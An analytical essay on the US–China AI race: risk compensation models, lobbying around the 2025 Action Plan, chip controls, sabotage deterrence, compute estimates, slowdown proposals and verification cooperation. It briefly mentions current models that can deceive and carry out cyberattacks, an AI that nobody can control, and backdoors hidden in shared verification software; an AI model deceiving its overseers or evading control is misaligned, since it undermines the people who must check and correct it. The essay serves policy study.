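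Safety improvements can lead people to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. Drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster, but they usually keep most of the safety benefit. In an AI race, competition can push developers to take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and colleagues that includes this effect.

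A safety improvement can tempt developers to build more powerful systems, but not if they are already building the most powerful systems they can. In that case, the improvement reduces the risk. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most when developers are careless. If developers are fairly careful, only large improvements are sure to help.

A better tool could even leave the world in more danger, but Modeling Cooperation says this requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Competition may waste some of the benefit of safety research, but the model gives no good reason to stop the research.

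Researchers are less sure which competitor is most likely to be reckless. Armstrong and colleagues found that an exact tie is the most dangerous case. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a tie can be safer than a race in which one state is slightly behind. In their model, states can wait until they understand a technology better, but a laggard that is highly hostile and fairly capable may not, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it has less need to gamble. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to hold back.

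There is some experimental evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also considered their opponent's previous moves. This was a simplified game, so it is modest evidence about individual behaviour and weaker evidence about governments.

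### What the result depends on

The most important assumption in all these models is that safety slows developers down. But if an unsafe product performs badly or doesn't sell, a developer that neglects safety falls behind. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

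In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A number θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Doubling both budgets multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ), where α and β measure how well extra computing power improves safety and performance. With both at 0.5:

- if θ = 0, the odds improve by about 41%;
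- if θ = 1, they stay the same;
- if θ = 2, they fall by about 29%.

A developer could double its safety budget and still build a more dangerous system if the spending did not keep up with the difficulty of making the system safe. Even complete figures on safety spending would therefore not be enough to show whether rivalry makes AI more dangerous.

It's unclear which value of θ fits today's AI. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control, which suggests a low θ for some kinds of safety. Checking a model for signs of deception delays its release, and customers may never notice the difference, so competition is more likely to reduce this kind of work. Developers in a race could therefore build good products that have little protection against rare disasters.

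The disadvantage of coming second matters too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the shared disaster would be, provided the winner gains a sizeable advantage. The reasoning is clearest for a government that is sure its rival will go ahead regardless. It expects to face the danger either way, so it seems to give up the advantage and gain nothing by holding back. The conclusion is much weaker if restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely.

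### Companies race too

Much of the pressure on AI developers comes from other companies in the same country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this race without any rivalry between states. In the model, three companies go from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule designed to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the probability is about 4%. The inputs come largely from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

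The companies hurry partly because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. To separate these causes, Gan removed them from the model one at a time. When Gan removed the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap between the two probabilities closed. That share depends on the order of removal and averaged 65% across the two orders. The average fell to 44% when Gan set the risk at full speed to 25% instead of 75%. On these assumptions, American companies could race dangerously among themselves even if China had no AI industry.

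Gan also tested forcing every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from an initial 5% to 25% while continuing to race. This reduced the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Slowing down helps much more in this model because it gives safety research time to accumulate before the most dangerous systems exist.

This is why Gan expects little change of pace from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan accepts that audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort. Restraint by one company, such as Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay a training run, would also achieve much less than a rule that applied to all of them.

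A government can regulate the AI race between companies in its own territory. Rivalry between states is harder to regulate because no authority stands above them, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. Fear of a foreign rival also gives a government a reason not to regulate the domestic race.

### Governments that cited the race

The United States has acted on that reasoning. After Trump rescinded Biden's executive order and its reporting duties in January 2025, the White House called the requirements onerous and a threat to "American technological leadership", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters had warned that without it the country would lose the race to China.

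Rivalry was the stated reason here, but it may not have been the only one. Trump objected to regulation on other grounds, and he might have rescinded his predecessor's order even without a Chinese rival.

The Chinese evidence is more ambiguous. In July 2023 China's internet regulator dropped a plan to require advance licences for all generative AI services, but kept security assessments, filings on algorithms, and strict controls on content. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, sees in this a narrower version of the American pattern. He acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from its public statements and successive drafts. A government that wanted only economic growth might have made the same change.

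Rivalry has also increased some safety work. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, gave the American safety institute a formal role in testing. In Britain, alignment funding grew after the government renamed its institute to emphasise security. Governments seem more willing to fund safety research they can also describe as national defence than to impose obligations on their own companies.

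### What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the US government invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, the plan was meant to sustain America's "AI dominance" and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies. These aims gave anyone who wanted to influence the plan a reason to mention China and the burden of regulation.

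OpenAI (2025) described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and objected to the 781 AI bills that American states had proposed that year. It argued that China benefits from such laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI asked for federal protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, in return for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government. The partnership would have included testing on secure federal premises and standards for safeguarding models. So OpenAI wanted testing to continue without states being able to require it.

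Abiri reports that Google similarly spoke of a "global AI competition" and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

Anthropic (2025) also wrote about American dominance, but it wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop thorough national security tests and tighten export controls. It also said that developers should be "required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed such risks existed. To make its case, it reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, and that Anthropic's own latest model was getting better at some relevant tasks.

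Anthropic's submission called for removing "barriers to rapid AI deployment at the federal agencies". Abiri quotes this without the last four words and presents Anthropic as another company using rivalry to seek regulatory relief. But the company was asking the government to adopt AI faster, which would help its sales, not to exempt it from safety rules. Its later comment on the finished plan, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, again used American leadership to argue for restrictions, in this case strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

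The companies could also support safety spending while opposing binding rules. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asked the government in its *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) to keep investing in the science of AI security and safety, which it called "still nascent". The companies can all use the results of government-funded research, whereas a binding rule can delay a product.

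In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. In a post that month, two of its executives described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead". Google thus linked the change to competition between states, but the pledge covered who could use its AI and for what, not how thoroughly the company tests its models.

This evidence shows how companies argue when they want something from the government. A company that dislikes state laws because they cost it money can still argue that those laws help China. Showing whether the race has changed how carefully companies work would require their internal budgets, or the number of weeks they spend on testing before and after a rival's release.

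### Do races weaken the countries that run them?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up oversight to win the race. He says its supporters want to win first and deal with the risks afterwards. He argues that each country that adopts the policy makes itself less secure, and that the result is "mutually assured deregulation", a play on the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. In his view, the policy makes sense only if a lead gained through speed will last, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

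Abiri's strongest evidence against a lasting lead is how fast Chinese developers caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, even though American private investment that year was more than ten times as high as Chinese.

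Small gaps in test scores can be misleading, because models of very different ability get nearly the same score on an easy test. In official hacking tests in 2026, China's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models, but GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched an American model only four months older. Abiri is probably right that leads last months rather than decades.

A few months matter more if AI is improving quickly. In Gan's scenario, racing companies cover the second half of the distance to superhuman scientific ability in about three months. At that pace, a country with a four-month lead could get there before its rival was halfway. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could accept all his figures and still want to race.

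Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation because they reduce uncertainty and attract investment. As he acknowledges, much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. It shows that rules needn't ruin an industry, but it offers little evidence of what a month of testing costs an AI company.

The burden also varies too much between rules for oversight in general to be called light or heavy. Reporting test results takes some staff time. The voluntary American procedure of 2026 gives the government access to a model for at most 30 days. The common rule in Gan's model adds more than four years.

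Abiri's case also contains a tension. If safety work barely slows a country down, Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't apply, and a racing country has no need to give up safety work. If it slows a country down a lot, rivalry explains why countries abandon it, but the supporters of deregulation are then right about the delay. Abiri can avoid the contradiction by arguing that politicians overestimate the delay, or that companies dislike oversight for other reasons. He does think the idea survives because it suits both politicians and companies.

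Winning an AI race may not make a country more secure. Abiri expects unregulated racing to bring cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. If a rival soon catches up, it gains the same dangerous abilities, and the country that hurried has only made them arrive sooner. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a more immediate concern that lower safety thresholds could put unreliable AI into American infrastructure and military systems, where adversaries could exploit its flaws.

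These drawbacks are real, but a government has to weigh them against the consequences of letting its rival win before it can conclude that racing is a mistake. Domestic rules also can't make foreign models safe. For example, an American law would not have strengthened Kimi K3's weak safeguards.

Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs allow a rough comparison. If two states race with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80%, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.2. If the leader instead commits to complete safety, the laggard wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls to slightly more than 10%. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than twice its payoff from racing. The laggard's payoff also rises, from 0.1 to about 0.9.

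In this example, racing weakens the country that wins, as Abiri claims. The calculation goes beyond the 2013 paper by assuming that the leader can make a binding promise that the laggard believes. With the same lead, restraint is better for the leader only while enmity is below about 0.87. Above that, the leader dislikes a rival's safe victory so much that it does better by racing, even at a very high risk of disaster.

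People who disagree about racing may therefore agree about the dangers of AI but disagree about how bad it would be if China, or America, won. OpenAI's contrast between democratic AI and "autocratic, authoritarian AI" encourages people to think a rival's victory would be very bad. If officials on both sides believe this, the model predicts that both will take fewer precautions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, so the rival's choice shouldn't be treated as fixed. They also argue that supporters of racing probably overestimate its benefits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments are strongest if each government can tell whether the other has slowed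 down. If it can't, a cautious state may give up its lead and still face the disaster it was trying to prevent.

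## Is keeping one's own country ahead a safety strategy?

A national lead in AI can make development safer if the leading country uses it to slow down when something goes wrong. In late 2026 the American lead looked too short to be enough on its own. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a leading advocate of the strategy, wants more time for safety work than the lead provides. Some strategists doubt that China would let the United States keep a decisive lead, and some researchers think talk of a race is a large part of the danger.

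### A lead as time to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so he thought it would be too dangerous for either the United States or China to hold back. If the United States were only a couple of months ahead, he argued, it would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, but with a lead of a year or two it could spend some of that time on safety research and still build superintelligence first. He also wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better, because a rival could catch up by stealing the latest model.

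Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) added a diplomatic plan. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

In a January 2025 essay, quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), Amodei compared two futures. In the first, China gets millions of advanced chips and the two powers may reach parity in AI. China could then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. In the second, China doesn't get the chips, and only the United States and its allies have the strongest models, at least for a time. Amodei said it was unclear whether the second would last.

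Opponents of American AI laws say that if the country slows itself down, China will jump ahead. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct". He proposes export controls on chips as a solution, because if they hold China back, the United States can regulate its own companies for safety without being overtaken. Testifying for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told senators that, of the factors policy could control, access to chips and chipmaking tools mattered most to the gap between the two countries.

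Controls are therefore an indirect safety measure. They don't make any model safer, and they help only if somebody uses the time they provide. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in them, because Chinese models compete with its own. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell the chips, and *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued against the controls all year.

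A lead might also help diplomacy. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* reports the paper's claim that a substantial lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt this. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance. Chinese officials could see an offer from a United States far ahead in AI the same way.

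### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was months away from an AI that would leave China defenceless, they would have little reason to wait. They could spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to corrupt its training runs or damage its equipment, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If each side expects this, neither should think that a bid for dominance will succeed.

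Hendrycks and his co-authors call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists to some degree, and want governments to make it more stable. For example, the two powers could agree on which actions count as escalation, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This is why they oppose a state crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner thought the United States would eventually need. Such a programme would concentrate an enormous number of chips where a rival could find them, and would make it obvious that the United States was seeking dominance, which the rival fears most. They still want the United States to make more chips at home and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and they don't oppose competition in general.

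MAIM works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Large data centres are hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power supply from the size and number of its cooling units. They judged that some buildings were in use partly because the images showed cooling fans turning. But the upper end of their estimate of the site's computing power was about four times the lower end. Images of cooling equipment also cannot show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Spies and intercepted messages would help, but a government would need to trust that intelligence enough to base an attack on it.

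A government would also need to know when to attack a rival's AI project. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but an AI system may improve a little every week without crossing any obvious threshold. Waiting for proof could mean acting too late, while attacking early could start a conflict over a project that was never going to succeed.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another weakness. In the Cold War, each side could wait because it could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, the threatened state has to strike first, against a rival that may have nuclear weapons and hasn't attacked anyone. Hatz mentions a suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues (2022) that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. That threat would protect the data centres that MAIM requires each side to be able to attack. Covert sabotage is a more believable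 threat than bombing, but it may only delay a project whose staff keep copies of the model and know how they built it.

A supporter of MAIM can reply that states will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it. If so, a longer American lead carries a danger that the lead-first argument leaves out. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window" to China. He cites a 2025 warning from the research firm FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI.

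### Does talk of a race create the danger?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes other countries feel threatened and makes it harder to discuss risks openly. If it sets off a real race, developers may neglect safety, and if somebody wins, too few people may hold too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing for superintelligence. He warned that Americans who insisted it was could start such a race.

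Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, doubts that "race" is the right metaphor for AI competition between the United States and China. In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, she agreed that the two countries compete, but said that a race has a finish line and coming second is worthless. That might describe AI if the first system able to improve itself pulls permanently ahead of the rest. If AI instead spreads gradually through many uses, being slightly ahead on a particular day matters very little. She said treating the contest as winner-take-all is risky because it makes some trade-offs look obviously right when they aren't.

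She also questioned the common view among safety advocates that having only a few leading developers would make them easier to coordinate and regulate. She saw the logic, but pointed out that a few people would then hold an extremely powerful technology, and that such concentrations of power have usually ended badly.

Avoiding race language wouldn't remove every cause of racing. Companies in the same country compete for customers whatever their governments say about China, and Chinese officials would resent chip controls even if American speeches were friendlier. Hostility still matters, though. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be more cautious when its lead is longer and when the rivals dislike each other less. Advocates of a lead try to lengthen it, while critics of race talk try to reduce hostility. Chip controls may lengthen the lead but increase hostility.

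There is some sign of this in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to take over his speciality within a year, but he kept working because he thought other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race", he wrote. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning is close to Amodei's with the countries reversed, though one researcher's thoughts about his career aren't government policy.

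### How long is the American lead?

The US lead over China is very large in computing power and much smaller in models. Huawei's Horinger site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI estimate that it has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in operation and 8,000 of an older type. Their combined computing power equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a common unit. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

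The uncertainty doesn't change that conclusion, because Horinger has about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity at the low end of their range and about 12% at the high end. Huawei's sales suggest that comparing two sites isn't misleading, even if China has spread its chips more widely. By their figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, these equal about 690,000 H100s, or three-fifths of Colossus 2 alone. China also has other chips, including some of Nvidia's, so its total is higher.

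Two more estimates from September 2026 help show where the shortage lies. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two companies' total output of computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts the power capacity of data centres of every kind.

| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
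| Computing power of a leading AI site | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Horinger: about 81,000 | 7% |
| Total computing power of chips produced | Nvidia: about 25 times Huawei's | Huawei | 4% |
| Data centre power capacity | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | About 43% |

China lacks advanced chips far more than it lacks buildings or electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US. It could, for instance, run more chips that are less efficient, but it would first have to make or buy them.

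Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Amodei puts American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In September 2025, Toner estimated the gap at about nine months, possibly more.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic attributes the difference partly to smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, and partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Skill also matters, since Chan told a House committee that Chinese companies had responded to the shortage with more efficient designs, such as models that use only part of their network for each piece of text.

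If distillation largely explains why rivals are so close behind, the United States may have more room to slow down than its lead in months implies. A company that learns from American models would have less to learn from if American progress slowed, so it would find overtaking harder than following. But distillation also makes the lead hard to lengthen, because rivals can learn from each new American model that people can use. Even strict secrecy may not keep rivals far behind. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite some of the tightest security of the time. Ord concluded that rivals in AI would also stay close behind, and that nobody should put off safety work until the end in the hope of a long lead.

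### Do chip controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

They probably do both, at different times. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to the controls. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve considerably by 2030, with more powerful chips and more of them linked into each system. But they think the controls restrict its most important ways to expand, and that it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by then.

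Chinese chips are becoming useful. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, though this doesn't show how well the servers perform. Another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, reported that its new chip beat Nvidia's older H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The article says Chinese companies also have to catch up in software and in making many chips work together.

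The controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy these products. But they can't explain the whole effort, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls.

The right policy depends partly on when the most dangerous AI arrives. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* found that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used around 100,000, and could possibly match runs of several hundred thousand. If the trend continued, a single run would need millions of chips by 2030, and China would struggle to keep up. Someone who expects superintelligence before then should care most about the present shortage, while someone who expects it in the 2040s should worry more that China will no longer need foreign chips, leaving Washington with no supply to restrict.

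American policy hasn't been a clean test of strict controls. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei has asked Congress for three bills that would tighten the rules.

Toner, whose centre's research helped lead to the controls, complained that officials had never agreed on what the controls were for. Politicians could support them simply because they hurt China. The purpose affects what Washington should monitor. If it wants to keep chips out of Chinese weapons, it should watch what the Chinese military buys. If it wants time for safety, it should also check whether its own companies are using that time.

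She was also uneasy about American plans to build huge data centres in the Gulf. OpenAI described its deal with the United Arab Emirates as "rooted in democratic values", but the country bans political parties and scores 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index. A coalition that keeps chips from China but sends hundreds of thousands to another autocracy may stay ahead, but democracies no longer hold that lead alone.

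### Is China racing for the same thing?

In 2025 Toner saw little sign that China's leaders shared Silicon Valley's belief in imminent human-level AI, though a few companies, such as DeepSeek, were betting on ever-larger models. Her evidence is now more than a year old, and Chinese developers have since released stronger models. Zimmermann wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026) that Kimi K3's maker was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company's ability to build a strong chatbot is little evidence of what the Communist Party wants to do with it.

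Bauschard points out that a country can lead in models, robots, factories or the number of people who use AI, and that different countries may lead in each. If China mainly wants AI in its factories, the United States could delay its most dangerous research without giving up much. If Chinese leaders secretly want superintelligence, or come to want it because Americans keep telling them it is decisive, the same delay could harm the United States.

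Amodei thinks the danger is too great to rely on Chinese restraint. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he predicts that projects linked to the Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, where he treats OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as a warning for the whole industry and admits to less serious incidents at Anthropic. The military concern doesn't depend on American companies being careful, and it would matter even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly.

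### What a six-week delay buys

A lead improves safety only if the leader gives some of it up by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that period. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so developers could use the time to study real failures. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

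On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

The six-week delay is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but the AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

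If that estimate is right, the delay also shortened the lead over China very little, at least as measured by when dangerous abilities arrive. Counting days leaves out the benefits Amodei wanted. Better security could stop a thief from stealing the weights and erasing the lead, and six weeks of alignment work might fix a fault that would otherwise have ended up in the model.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much of this will happen. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', and they may be able to answer that question. According to Parekh, OpenAI also slowed down, disclosing the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

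Amodei's other measure, a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, may have more effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects a 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Lifland expects the longer wait to delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

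Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would lose little because they could keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These forecasts are uncertain, and two results from one forecasting model are not independent evidence. Still, 126 days is a sixth to a third of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

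The lead also falls short. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so a lead of 6 to 12 months could at best cover the low end of his range, and only if the United States used all of it. Lifland thinks even two years would be far too little. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and raced, he would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while finding ways to slow China down. Staying ahead is his fallback, whereas Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

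Amodei wants Washington to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping the chip controls. Many employees of leading AI companies also support an international effort. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools for jointly slowing automated AI development, because those tools don't yet exist.

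## Which safety work can rival governments share?

Rival governments can most easily share written standards of good practice and ways to check that each side keeps its promises. Sharing tests of dangerous AI abilities is much riskier, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. By mid-November neither had publicly explained what would count as serious or who would receive the warnings.

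American and Chinese researchers have worked together for much longer than their governments have. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since. Most American papers in the field still have no foreign co-author.

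### How cooperation can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a government that cooperates with a rival on AI safety:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for instance, made them easier to control but also more useful.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the government itself, which matters most to whichever country is ahead.
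- It may expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
- It may give a dishonest partner an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of work, with the results below.

| Kind of work | Effect on AI abilities | Secrets at stake | Openings for harm |
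|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about models, chips or data centres) | Usually small | Chip designs, data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Very small | Few, if they record what both sides already know | Little direct harm, though states can push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computers) | Some, because the same tools can serve ordinary AI research | Details of national computing systems | Tampering, or misuse of shared computers |
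| Evaluations (tests of models) | Small, except for techniques that draw out a model's full ability | Many for cyberattacks, few for false or biased answers | Serious if partners get access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas, but they don't tell governments to avoid the other two. They assess only the dangers of cooperating and leave the benefits to later work, so a project could do well in their analysis because it achieves very little. They all work at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might have worried more about inspections by a country that is ahead in AI.

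### A meter for computing power and a test of weapons knowledge

Suppose the two governments promised to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and China declared a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, the chips could pass the threshold in under twelve days. An inspector who counted them, like an analyst with a satellite image, could therefore tell that the centre could have trained such a model, but not whether it did.

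Inspectors need evidence of how the chips were used. Researchers have proposed hardware that would record a chip's activity, and have also proposed mathematical proofs that a developer trained a model as it claims. These methods are immature, and any recording device would have to resist tampering by the data center's owners.

American and Chinese engineers could develop such a meter together with fairly little risk. The work wouldn't make anyone's models more capable, and both sides would learn the same things from it. The risk is greater once inspectors use the meter, since they might notice how the building is protected from intruders. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the host can inspect them before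 take-off. An AI meter could similarly report only one agreed figure. To guard against backdoors, the two sides could publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws in it.

If the United States shared a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the questions and marking guide would reveal the knowledge that states guard. The testers would also need their best techniques for getting a model to perform well, and those techniques can improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" once raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. The scoring system could also help a government that wanted a model with this ability, because it would show whether each version was closer to having it.

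Some material is safe to share once the questions, answers and techniques are removed. Rivals could exchange statistical methods, ways to check that a model hasn't seen the questions in training, and software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect. Each could then test its own models with its own secret questions. But neither would know whether the other's questions were hard enough, so Washington would have little reason to trust a reassuring result from Beijing, and vice versa.

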